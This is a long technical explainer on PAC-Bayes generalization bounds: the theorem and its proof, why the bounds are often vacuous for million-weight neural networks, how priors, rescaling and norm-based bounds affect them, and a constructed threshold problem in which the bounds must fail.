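# Why PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks are often vacuous, and what the C-bound offers for majority votes

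## Risk, random classifiers and the PAC-Bayes theorem

PAC-Bayes bounds come from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule learned from examples will work on new ones. They use a classifier's error rate on its training data to calculate an upper limit on its error rate on new data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", because the limit holds with a high probability that the user picks. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over classifiers, one fixed before the data arrive and one chosen afterwards. The bounds apply to almost any learning method, so they are an obvious tool for explaining why neural networks with millions of adjustable parameters predict well on new data. For such networks, though, the calculated limit is often no lower than the error rate of random guessing.

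PAC-Bayes bounds lose precision in a different way for classifiers that decide by vote, such as random forests (large collections of decision trees). The bounds limit the average error of the voters, but a vote can be far more accurate than its average voter. The C-bound, which Lacasse and colleagues introduced in 2006, narrows that gap by taking into account how often the voters disagree. Both subjects involve two kinds of bound. An oracle bound relates true quantities that are unknown, while a certified bound has a right-hand side that can be computed from data and holds with a stated probability. A certified bound can be loose even when the oracle bound behind it is tight.

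### Risk, and what makes a bound vacuous

Suppose that examples, each an input x with its correct label y, come independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. The risk R(h) of a classifier h is the probability that h mislabels a new example. Its empirical risk R_S(h) is the fraction of errors it makes on a sample S of m examples. We can compute the empirical risk and would like to know the risk.

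If someone fixes h before looking at the sample, this is easy. The errors behave like m tosses of a biased coin, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

With m = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.039. The probability here concerns only the draw of the sample. Foong, Burt and Antorán (2021), in *An Introduction to PAC-Bayes*, warn readers with Bayesian habits that the known sample counts as random but the unknown distribution of examples does not. A confidence of 95% means that if many people each drew 1000 examples and computed the limit, no more than about one in twenty would get a limit below the true risk.

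The argument fails for a learned classifier, because the learner picks h after seeing S. If 1000 classifiers each assign one of two labels at random to every example in a sample of ten, each has a 1 in 1024 chance of making no errors, but the chance that at least one of them makes none is about 62%. A learner that minimises training error will pick a classifier with no errors if there is one. The usual fix is the union bound, which splits the failure probability δ among M candidates and so replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example with 100 classifiers, 1000 examples and a best empirical risk of 0.26, where the resulting upper limit on the true risk is a usable 0.322.

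Alquier then tries a small neural network with 100 hidden units, inputs of 10,000 pixels and weights that can only be −1 or +1. There are 2^1,000,100 such networks. With 10,000 training images and no training errors at all, the formula gives a limit of about 5.9 on a probability. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently from raising 2/0.05 instead of 2 to that power. The moral is the same.)

A bound of 5.9 is vacuous in the strict sense because every risk is at most 1. A bound is vacuous in a practical sense if it is no lower than the error rate of random guessing, which is 1/2 for two equally common labels and 9/10 for ten. Alquier remarks that even a million images would leave the bound vacuous. The formula then gives 0.59, which is vacuous only in the practical sense, since it is below 1 but above the 1/2 error rate of a coin toss.

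### Distributions over classifiers

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the single learned classifier with a distribution over classifiers. The prior P is a distribution fixed without the data used in the bound. The learner may choose the posterior Q, a distribution over the same classifiers, after seeing those data. The names are a little misleading, since Q can be any distribution and need not be a Bayesian posterior, as lecture notes from the University of Washington point out. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, keep the word "prior" mainly because earlier work used it.

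The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = E_{h∼Q} ln( Q(h) / P(h) ),

where E_{h∼Q} means the average over classifiers h drawn from Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if Q gives weight to a classifier that P excludes. If P spreads its weight evenly over M classifiers and Q puts everything on one of them, KL(Q‖P) = ln M, which is the price that appeared in the union bound. But a Q that stays spread evenly over half of the M classifiers costs only ln 2, however large M is. This is why the method can handle infinite families of classifiers, for which a count of candidates is useless.

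Given Q, we can classify an input in two natural ways. The Gibbs classifier G draws a voter from Q for each prediction and returns that voter's label. Its risk R(G) is the Q-weighted average of the voters' risks. The majority vote B is deterministic and returns the label with the largest total Q-weight among the voters. Its risk is R(B).

Three voters are enough to show how much the Gibbs risk and the majority vote's risk can differ. Suppose each voter has weight 1/3 and misclassifies two of six equally likely inputs. The Gibbs risk is then 1/3, whichever two inputs each voter gets wrong.

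| Inputs that voters 1, 2 and 3 get wrong | Gibbs risk | Majority-vote risk |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | 1/3 | 0 |
| {1,2}, {1,2}, {1,2} | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,3} | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the top row, two correct voters always outvote the mistaken one. In the bottom row, two mistaken voters outvote the correct one on inputs 1, 2 and 3, and the vote makes more errors than any single voter. So the Gibbs risk, which PAC-Bayes theorems bound, does not by itself determine the risk of the vote.

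### The theorem

The theorem compares the Gibbs classifier's empirical risk R_S(G), the average training error of the voters under Q, with its true risk R(G). It uses the divergence between two coin flips with probabilities q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) shows that the probability that a coin with bias p comes up heads in a fraction q of m tosses is e^(−m·kl(q‖p)), up to a factor between 1/(m + 1) and 1. This makes kl(q‖p) the right measure for comparing error rates.

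Fix P and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m examples, the following holds for all posteriors Q at once:

kl( R_S(G) ‖ R(G) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / m.

Shawe-Taylor and Williamson gave a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds, in a square-root form, in 1998 and 1999. Langford and Seeger introduced kl in 2001, with m + 1 where the statement above has 2√m. Maurer introduced the 2√m in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004), and calls the gain "not spectacular, but significant" if one looks at the confidence. With 10,000 examples, if an older version with ln(2m) gives a limit with failure probability 1/100, Maurer's gives the same limit with failure probability below 1/10,000.

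### Why it is true

The proof is short, and each restriction in the theorem comes from a particular line of it. For every classifier h, let

φ(h) = m · kl( R_S(h) ‖ R(h) ),

which is large when the training error of h is a poor guide to its risk. The learner chooses Q, perhaps so as to favour just such misleading classifiers, and we need to control the average of φ under Q.

A change of measure comes first. For any function φ,

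E_Q φ ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P e^φ.

This follows from writing φ as the logarithm of (Q/P)·(P/Q)·e^φ and averaging under Q. The factor Q/P contributes KL(Q‖P), leaving the average of ln((P/Q)·e^φ). By Jensen's inequality, this is at most the logarithm of the average of (P/Q)·e^φ under Q. Q cancels in that average, which is therefore at most Z = E_P e^φ. The learner's choice of Q affects the bound only through KL(Q‖P), because the other term, ln Z, depends on the sample but not on Q.

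Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. Applied to Z, it gives Z ≤ E_S[Z]/δ with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, where E_S averages over samples. This is a single event involving one number, Z, and when it occurs the bound holds for every Q.

It remains to find the mean of Z, which averages e^φ over P and then over samples. Because P does not depend on the sample, we can swap the two averages and deal with one fixed h at a time. Let p be the risk of h. The number k of errors in m examples follows a binomial distribution, so the mean of e^φ(h) is a sum over k of

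(m choose k) · p^k (1 − p)^(m−k) · ( (k/m)/p )^k · ( (1 − k/m)/(1 − p) )^(m−k).

Every p cancels. Chugg and colleagues (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, do the calculation in four lines. The sum that survives, which Germain and colleagues call ξ(m), is the same for all classifiers with risk strictly between 0 and 1:

ξ(m) = Σ (m choose k) · (k/m)^k · (1 − k/m)^(m−k), with k running from 0 to m.

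Each term is the probability of exactly k errors when the true error rate is k/m. Each is at most 1, so the sum is at most m + 1, which is enough to prove the older version of the theorem. But most of the terms are much smaller than 1, and Maurer uses Stirling's formula for factorials to show that the sum lies between √m and 2√m. For m = 1000, the sum is about 40.3, compared with 63.2 for 2√m and 1001 for the simpler bound m + 1.

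Finally, kl is convex, so Jensen's inequality, now applied to kl, gives kl(R_S(G)‖R(G)) ≤ E_Q kl(R_S(h)‖R(h)). Multiply by m and chain the pieces together:

m · kl( R_S(G) ‖ R(G) ) ≤ E_Q φ ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ).

Most of this argument does not depend on kl. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) repeats it with an arbitrary convex function, as Germain and colleagues also do, and different functions yield different known bounds. Alquier reads the literature as showing that no other choice seems to beat kl on average, apart from the ln(2√m) term. Seldin notes that for one classifier fixed in advance, a direct argument removes this term and leaves ln(1/δ), but it does not combine with the change of measure. Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step, and shows that removing the √m, if it is possible at all, would take a completely different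 proof.

### From the inequality to a number

The theorem limits a divergence, and a user wants a limit on R(G). Call the right-hand side c. One way to extract the limit is Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)². Liao (2020), in *Notes on PAC Bayes*, has a quick proof: the difference of the two sides, as a function of q, has second derivative 1/(q(1 − q)) − 4. This is never negative, because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. The difference is therefore convex, and since it is zero and flat at q = p, it is never below zero. Substituting into the theorem gives McAllester's square-root form, with better constants than the original:

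R(G) ≤ R_S(G) + √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / 2m ).

This form is easy to read but looser. The exact alternative is to invert kl by finding the largest p for which kl(R_S(G)‖p) ≤ c. There is no closed formula for this p in general, but kl(R_S(G)‖p) is zero at p = R_S(G) and increases as p moves towards 1, so a computer can find it by bisection.

Germain and colleagues give an example with KL(Q‖P) = 5, m = 1000, δ = 0.05 and an empirical Gibbs risk of 0.30. A divergence of 5 nats corresponds to a uniform prior over about 148 classifiers and a posterior concentrated on one of them. They use the exact sum ξ(1000) instead of 2√m, so the numerator is 5 + ln(40.3/0.05) ≈ 11.69, and dividing by m gives c ≈ 0.0117. The upper limit on the true Gibbs risk is the largest p for which the divergence between 0.30 and p is at most c. This divergence is 0.0216 at p = 0.40, 0.0056 at 0.35 and 0.0124 at 0.375,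 and a finer search gives an upper limit of 0.373. A search below 0.30 gives a lower limit of 0.233, so with 95% confidence the true Gibbs risk lies between 0.233 and 0.373.

The table varies the other ingredients while keeping the empirical risk at 0.30 and m and δ unchanged. The third row is Germain and colleagues' figure; the others follow from the formulas.

| Method | Upper limit on risk |
|---|---|
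| One classifier fixed in advance, kl inverted | 0.336 |
| Gibbs classifier, Q = P, kl inverted with ξ(m) | 0.355 |
| Gibbs classifier, KL = 5, kl inverted with ξ(m) | 0.373 |
| Gibbs classifier, KL = 5, kl inverted with 2√m | 0.374 |
| Gibbs classifier, KL = 5, square-root form with 2√m | 0.378 |
| Gibbs classifier, KL = 5, McAllester's 1999 constants | 0.429 |

At this error rate the choice between kl and the square root makes little difference, but it matters a great deal when the training error is close to zero, as it usually is for neural networks. For q = 0 the inversion has a closed form, p = 1 − e^(−c). With KL = 5, m = 1000 and no training errors, the theorem as stated gives 0.012, whereas the square-root form gives 0.078. Seldin presents a refinement of Pinsker's inequality that explains the gap: R(G) ≤ R_S(G) + √(2c·R_S(G)) + 2c. When the training error is zero, the square-root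 term is also zero, and the excess shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m.

The same formulas show how large KL(Q‖P) can be before the bound reaches 1/2. With an empirical risk of 0.30 and 1000 examples, this happens at about 76 nats. With no training errors, the bound stays below 1/2 only while KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) is less than 0.69 nats per training example, and for large networks the divergence can easily be far greater than that. The kl form stays below 1 whenever the empirical risk is below 1, because kl(q‖p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. A useless bound can therefore have a value like 0.9999, which is not vacuous under the strict definition.

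### What the guarantee covers

Foong and colleagues stress that word order matters. "For every classifier, with high probability" is the weak statement that failed for the 1000 random labellers, whereas "with high probability, for every classifier" still holds whichever classifier the learner chooses. The PAC-Bayes theorem has this second form, with distributions Q in place of classifiers, so a learner can search for the Q with the smallest right-hand side and report that value without correcting for the search. For some variants of the bound, the best Q has an explicit formula. Alquier shows that minimising R_S(G) + KL(Q‖P)/λ, for a fixed positive λ, gives each classifier a weight proportional to P(h)·e^(−λ·R_S(h)), which is its prior weight discounted exponentially for training error.

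Unlike Q, the prior P must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. If it could, the learner could find a classifier that had memorised the training labels, put all of P and Q on it, and report KL(Q‖P) = 0 and a tiny upper bound on the risk. The proof swaps the averages over P and over the sample, which requires P to stay fixed as the sample varies. P may still depend on other data. Seeger used this early on by splitting the sample, choosing the prior on one part and computing the bound on the rest, although this reduces m.

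The last restriction is that the theorem covers only the Gibbs classifier. Both R_S(G) and R(G) are averages over Q, and the final step of the proof uses that. Individual voters can therefore be much worse than a limit of 0.373 on the average. For one classifier drawn from Q and then kept, Alquier gives a separate theorem, in which ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for the classifier drawn replaces its average KL(Q‖P), and the confidence level covers the random draw of the classifier as well as the sample. Neither result bounds the risk of the classifier at the centre of Q, which for a neural network is usually the one people want to deploy. For the majority vote, the Gibbs limit alone gives only a limit twice as large. In Germain and colleagues' example that is 0.746, above the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss, even though the vote might make hardly any errors.

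## A million-parameter network with a standard Gaussian prior

For a large neural network, whether the bound is useful depends almost entirely on how KL(Q‖P) compares with the number m of training examples. With m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithmic term ln(2√m/δ) is only about 9 nats, so we can ignore it. Large networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, so we can also set the empirical risk to zero. The square-root form of the theorem then bounds the Gibbs risk by √(KL/(2m)), and exact inversion of kl bounds it by 1 − e^(−KL/m).

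### How large the divergence can be

The table gives the largest divergence for which each form stays below three thresholds, with the value for m = 50,000 in brackets.

| Threshold | Square-root form | kl form |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, guessing between two labels | 0.50m (25,000) | 0.69m (34,700) |
| 9/10, guessing among ten labels | 1.62m (81,000) | 2.30m (115,000) |
| 1, the strict sense of "vacuous" | 2m (100,000) | no limit |

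A divergence of 3m gives a bound of 1.22 in the square-root form and 0.95 in the kl form. Only the first is strictly vacuous, since it exceeds 1, but both are above the 0.9 error rate of guessing uniformly among ten labels. The word "non-vacuous" therefore means little without the formula and the number of labels.

### What a million weights cost

Most work on neural networks makes P and Q Gaussian, because the divergence then has a closed formula. The Gibbs classifier is the trained network with fresh random noise added to its weights for each prediction. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, give the formula for general Gaussians. If the weights are independent under both distributions, it splits into a sum with one term per weight:

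ln(σ/s) + s²/2σ² − 1/2 + (w − w₀)²/2σ².

Here w₀ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior for that weight, w is the trained value, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The first three terms are the penalty for precision, which is zero when s = σ and grows as s shrinks. The last term is the penalty for the distance between w and w₀. A standard Gaussian prior has w₀ = 0 and σ = 1 for every weight.

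Suppose a network has a million weights and works only if the noise on each has a standard deviation of at most s = 0.1, a tenth of the prior's. Suppose also that the means haven't shifted from the prior's, which keeps the KL divergence as small as possible. Each weight then adds ln 10 + 0.005 − 0.5 ≈ 1.81 nats to the divergence, for a total of about 1.8 million. With m = 50,000 training examples, the square-root bound is 4.25, and the kl form gives a bound only about 2 × 10^-16 below 1. Lowering the kl bound to 1/2 would take about 2.6 million examples. With 50,000 examples, the same bound would allow only about 19,000 weights of this precision, with the rest distributed exactly as in the prior.

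A divergence of 5,000 nats would give a respectable bound of 0.095 in the kl form. Optimised posteriors for small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have divergences close to this. Spread evenly over a million weights, 5,000 nats is 0.005 nats per weight, which is enough to narrow a weight's standard deviation to 93% of the prior's or to move its mean by a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, but not both.

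The divergence can be large even without Gaussians. Alquier's network with weights of −1 or +1, whose bound came to 5.9, has a divergence of exactly ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per weight under a uniform prior, or about 693,000 nats for its 1,000,100 weights. That is well under half of the Gaussian total, but with 10,000 images it is still 69 nats per image. Since the kl form passes 1/2 at ln 2 nats per example, a bound with a uniform prior over binary weights needs roughly one training example per weight just to match a coin toss. A prior that favours networks with short descriptions can give some of them a much smaller divergence than a uniform prior, which gives every network the same one.

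### Precision and distance from the centre

How much noise a trained network tolerates and how far training moves its weights are properties of the network. Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis is that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. In such a region s can be large. The width and centre of the prior are instead part of how the bound is computed, and a standard Gaussian is a poor choice of both.

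To see how poor, suppose every weight tolerates the same noise s, and let Δ be the root-mean-square distance of the trained weights from the prior's centre. Minimising the total over σ gives σ² = s² + Δ², and at that width the average cost per weight is

½ ln( 1 + Δ²/s² ).

P must not depend on the trained weights, but the best width does. Dziugaite and Roy therefore fix a fine grid of widths in advance and split the failure probability δ among them, as John Langford and Rich Caruana had done for much smaller networks. At the width where their search starts, this adds about 12 nats, which is negligible on this scale.

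They also move the centre. A network's initial weights are random numbers drawn before training, so P may depend on them, and Dziugaite and Roy report much better bounds with the prior centred there than at zero. Suppose, as an illustration, that the initial weights have a typical size of 0.04, that training moves them by a typical 0.01 in directions unrelated to their starting values, and that the network tolerates noise of 0.03. For a million weights and 50,000 examples:

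| Prior | Nats per weight | Total | kl-form limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 1 | 3.01 | 3.0 million | indistinguishable from 1 |
| Centre 0, best width | 0.53 | 530,000 | 0.99998 |
| Centre at the initial weights, best width | 0.053 | 53,000 | 0.65 |

Two changes to the prior cut the divergence by a factor of 57 for the same network. The resulting error bound is still worse than a coin toss, and the remaining divergence does depend on the network. For the bound to fall below 1/2, the network would have to tolerate noise about 3.7 times as large as the distance its weights typically moved, and reducing the divergence to 5,000 nats would require tolerating noise ten times that distance.

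### Weights that compensate for one another

The calculation so far adds independent noise to every weight. In a real network, a change in one weight can often cancel a change in another. For example, k weights might affect the output only through their sum, and the sum divided by √k might need to be accurate to 0.1. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a Gaussian posterior with correlated noise can leave every other combination of these weights as wide as the prior, so its KL divergence from the prior is 1.81 nats. A posterior with independent noise can control the sum only by making all k weights precise, which raises the divergence to 1.81k nats.

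This loss comes from the computation, since the network is the same in both cases. Dziugaite and Roy point out that strongly dependent weights limit the size of an axis-aligned region of good solutions, and suggest finding small groups of such weights and fitting their correlations. Some shortcut of this kind is necessary because a full covariance matrix for a million weights would have about half a trillion distinct entries.

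### Many weight vectors, one function

The risk of a network depends only on the function it computes, but KL(Q‖P) compares distributions over weights, and different weights can give the same function. The divergence between the distributions over functions that Q and P induce is never larger than KL(Q‖P), but nobody knows how to calculate it for a large network.

Permutations are the simplest case. Swapping two hidden units and their connections leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent arrangements. Dziugaite and Roy consider a posterior that spreads its probability evenly over a finite set of such rearrangements. If the rearrangements leave the prior unchanged, this lowers the divergence by at most the logarithm of their number. For one layer of 600 units, ln(600!) is about 3,240 nats. A network with three such layers has about 1.2 million weights on MNIST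 images, and all its permutations together could lower the divergence by at most 9,700 nats, less than half a per cent of the total at 1.81 nats per weight. Permutations therefore cannot explain a bound of 4.25. They could matter once other improvements have brought the divergence down to several thousand nats. But the rearrangements do change a prior centred at the initial weights, and it is centred there partly because random initialisation has already selected one arrangement.

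Rescaling can have a far larger effect. Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by a positive number a and dividing all the weights out of it by a leaves the function unchanged. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a network of one hidden unit, f(x) = w₂·max(w₁x, 0), in which the noise on each weight is as large as the weight. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and a standard Gaussian prior, the divergence after rescaling is a² + 1/a² − 1. This is 1 nat at a = 1, 99 nats at a = 10 and about a million nats at a = 1000, although the three posteriors make identical predictions.

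The remedy is to pick the scaling with the smallest divergence. This needs no new theorem, because the PAC-Bayes bound already holds for all posteriors at once, including every rescaled copy of Q. Rouchouse and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities between the divergences from different approaches. From smallest to largest, these are the divergence for a representation that merges all rescaled copies of a network, the divergence under the best random rescaling (where a may depend on the weights drawn), the divergence under the best fixed rescaling, and the raw divergence between weight distributions. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, by which applying the same map to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them.

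Only the fixed rescaling is practical to compute. The merged representation consists of products of weights along paths through the network, together with the signs of the weights. Products of Gaussian variables are not Gaussian, and paths that share a weight are not independent, so no usable formula exists. For fixed rescalings and a Gaussian prior centred at zero, Rouchouse and colleagues show that the divergence is strictly convex in the logarithms of the scaling factors. It therefore has a single minimum, which an algorithm converges to by adjusting one unit at a time with an explicit formula for each step.

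The experiments tested rescaling on fully connected networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, trained on MNIST, and on a convolutional network with about 5.2 million weights, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Rescaling typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half, as expected when the bound scales with the square root of the divergence. Some bounds that had been above 1 fell below it, which makes them non-vacuous in the strict sense.

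The MNIST settings suggest that the gain comes from hidden units having far more incoming weights than outgoing ones. The prior had standard deviation 1 and the posterior 0.03, so every weight added at least 3.0 nats to the KL divergence. A hidden unit with 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, and 10 outgoing ones therefore adds 2,388 nats, ignoring the means. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing ones by 10 raises the incoming noise to 0.3. Each incoming weight then adds only 0.75 nats, while each outgoing weight adds 5.3, and the total falls to 640 nats. The larger incoming means offset part of this reduction.

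So the optimised rescaling undoes an unlucky choice of units and also partly corrects a prior that is much too wide for most of the weights. Some of the fourfold reduction might disappear with a better prior. Even the full reduction would only lower the square-root bound in the million-weight example from 4.25 to 2.13, which is still vacuous. It is unknown how much further the merged representation would reduce it.

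### The slack in Pinsker's inequality

The square-root form relies on Pinsker's inequality, and exact inversion removes all the slack this introduces. At 5,000 nats and 50,000 examples, the square root gives 0.224 and exact inversion gives 0.095, so using the square root more than doubles the bound. At 1.8 million nats, the square root gives a bound above 1, and exact inversion gives one just below 1, which is still useless.

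In an experiment, Dziugaite and Roy gave MNIST images random labels, each decided by a fair coin toss, and trained a network with 600 hidden units and 472,000 weights until its error on the 55,000 training images was 0.7%. Its test error was 50.8%. They then searched for a posterior with a low bound. The best one they found had a training error of 11.2% and a divergence of 201,131 nats, for which they report a square-root term of 1.352. Inverting kl for the same posterior gives an upper bound on the error of about 0.989.

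The network had memorised coin-toss labels, on which every classifier has a true risk of 1/2, so no better method of calculation could have given a valid bound much below 1/2. The same architecture generalises well when the labels are genuine, so a bound that depends only on the architecture cannot explain its success.

### Bounds built from weight norms

A different approach replaces the numerical divergence with a formula in the sizes of the weight matrices. The hope is to drop the number of weights from the bound altogether. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derive such a formula from the PAC-Bayes theorem. It applies to the trained network itself, without noise. The price is a stricter training error R_{S,γ}, which also counts an example as an error if the score of the correct label beats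 the highest other score by no more than γ. (The literature calls this difference a margin.)

The proof starts from noise so small that, for at least half of the draws, it changes no output score by γ/4 or more on any possible input. The difference between two scores then changes by less than γ/2, so noise cannot overturn a decision that the network makes with a gap of γ. Restricting the posterior to these harmless draws at most doubles its divergence, apart from a small constant, and gives

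R(w) ≤ R_{S,γ}(w) + 4√( [ KL + ln(6m/δ) ] / (m − 1) ).

It remains to find out how much noise is harmless. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Neyshabur and colleagues follow a perturbation through the network layer by layer. If the noise matrices U_i are small enough, inputs of length at most B produce an output change of at most

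e·B · ∏‖W_i‖₂ · Σ ‖U_i‖₂/‖W_i‖₂.

They choose the largest noise that this inequality permits, and give the prior the same width and a centre at zero. For a ReLU network with d layers of at most h units, the result is

R(w) ≤ R_{S,γ}(w) + O( √( [ B² d² h ln(dh) · ∏‖W_i‖₂² · Σ ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂² + ln(dm/δ) ] / (γ²m) ) ).

The number of weights no longer appears in the bound, but the product of spectral norms can be very large. Twenty layers with spectral norm 2, each able to stretch a vector to at most twice its length, multiply the bound by about a million.

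Even without that product, the bound's values are poor. Neyshabur and colleagues do not evaluate their bound on a trained network, but the proof contains explicit constants, so we can calculate it for a network with four layers of 500 × 500 weights, a million in all, where B, γ and every spectral norm equal 1. The permitted noise then has a standard deviation of 0.00009. The divergence is smallest when every matrix has rank one, so that each layer passes on a single direction and loses the rest. In that case the divergence is 254 million nats and, with 50,000 examples, the added term is about 285. If the matrices are orthogonal, which preserves all directions equally, the divergence is 127 billion nats and the term is about 6,400.

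Much of this comes from the narrow prior. Its width equals that of the noise, so the KL divergence comes entirely from the distance between the means, which makes it very large. If we keep the noise for the orthogonal case but use the best prior width, the formula ½ ln(1 + Δ²/s²) gives 6.2 nats per weight and an added term of about 45. That is about 140 times smaller, but still far too large to be useful. The bound also depends on the number of weights again, which the norms were supposed to replace. *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) tried prior variances between 0.05 and 200 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and also found that tuning them could tighten its bound.

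Pitas, Vandergheynst and Davies (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, improve the estimate of harmless noise for convolutional layers, which apply a small filter across the whole image. They give values of order √(10⁴/m) for LeNet-5, a small digit recogniser, and √(10⁵/m) for the larger image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the first value is about 0.4, but it is not a meaningful bound because it leaves out constants that would multiply it by more than 100. Pitas and colleagues also assume that all spectral norms are close to 1, an assumption they call "quite strong". They acknowledge that, on real trained networks, their bound is still worse than one obtained by counting parameters.

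Other comparisons also omit factors. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) evaluates several norm-based bounds on a VGG-19 network with 92.45% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, leaving out depth and logarithmic factors. *On Tighter Generalization Bound for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also omits logarithmic factors and describes its values as estimates of the bounds. We can use such values to rank the bounds, but not to guarantee anything about a network's risk.

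Dziugaite and Roy computed a complete bound from norms, though not a PAC-Bayes one. It uses the path norm, which sums the absolute products of weights along all paths from input to output and does not change under rescaling. They shrank the initial weights from 0.04 to 0.0001 to lower the bound at the start of training, but it still rose above 1 within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen appreciably below chance. Penalising the path norm during training kept the bound below 1 only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stayed at 20% or 30%, and even then the bound was no better than guessing.

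Norms may still indicate which tasks are hard. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) measures the norm expression for VGG-19 networks on three image datasets and reports that it grows with the difficulty of the task. This agrees with earlier results in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017), which proved a similar bound by a different method. However, a quantity that grows with difficulty can still be thousands of times too large as a bound on risk.

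*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that all weights are equally sensitive. It lets the noise differ between directions and calculates the best shape for it, with less noise where the output is more sensitive. If only K directions per layer matter, where K is the number of labels, the factor h ln(dh) in the bound becomes K. For the four-layer example with ten labels, this would reduce the bound from 285 to about 15 if the constants stayed the same. The product of spectral norms remains in this bound. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019) avoids that product by using the network's noise tolerance on its training data instead of a worst case over all possible inputs.

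## Constructed problems in which the bounds must fail

Better priors can shrink the divergences calculated so far, sometimes by a large factor, but a good enough prior does not always exist. Theorists have constructed problems that are easy to learn but in which some or all PAC-Bayes bounds must fail. Most of the classifiers in these problems are much simpler than a deep network, so how much the results imply for real networks is a separate question.

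### Thresholds on a line

Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to n. A threshold classifier h_k outputs −1 for inputs up to k and +1 above k. Suppose some threshold labels every input correctly. A learner that sets k to the largest training example labelled −1 makes no training errors, and errs only on new inputs between k and the true boundary. The chance that m examples all miss a stretch of probability ε is at most e^(−εm), so with probability at least 1 − δ the risk is at most ln(1/δ)/m. For m = 1000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.003 for every n.

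The PAC-Bayes bound for the same learner does depend on n. If the inputs are uniform and the boundary is at n/2, k is typically below the boundary by no more than a few multiples of n/m. The posterior puts all its weight on this one k, so even a prior chosen with full knowledge of the distribution gives an average divergence of about ln(n/m) + 1 nats. For 64-bit numbers, n is 2^64, the divergence is about 38 nats, and the kl form gives a limit of about 0.045. This is 15 times the direct bound but still useful. The limit reaches 1/2 only when n is about 10^300.

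A different learner could avoid the problem by considering only 1000 evenly spaced thresholds, which would make the KL term ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats for any n. But this works only if the inputs are spread out. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) proves that for every learner, there is some distribution on which the PAC-Bayes bound gives no useful guarantee.

Fix whole numbers m, n > 1 and a γ between 0 and 1. For every algorithm that turns samples of size m into posteriors Q, there is a distribution of examples, labelled without error by some threshold, such that for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, at least one of the following holds:

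KL(Q‖P) = Ω̃( (γ²/m²) · log(Φ/m) ), or R(G) > 1/2 − γ − m/Φ,

where Φ = log^(m)(n) / (10m/γ)^(3m).

Here log^(m) is the logarithm applied m times, and Ω̃ denotes a lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. The distribution may depend on the learner, but the same distribution must work for every prior, even one chosen with knowledge of the distribution. For fixed m and γ, Φ grows without limit as n does. So if the inputs can be any whole numbers, for every learner and every number N there is a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/16, either the divergence exceeds N or the Gibbs risk exceeds 1/4. An ordinary learner needs fewer than 50 examples to get its risk below 1/4 with 99% confidence.

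Livni and Moran first find the bad distribution using Ramsey theory, the study of regular patterns that appear in any sufficiently large structure. They show that every learner has a set of at least Φ inputs on which its predictions depend, up to a small tolerance, only on the order and labels of the training examples, not their values. The bad distribution is uniform on this set, with the boundary in the middle.

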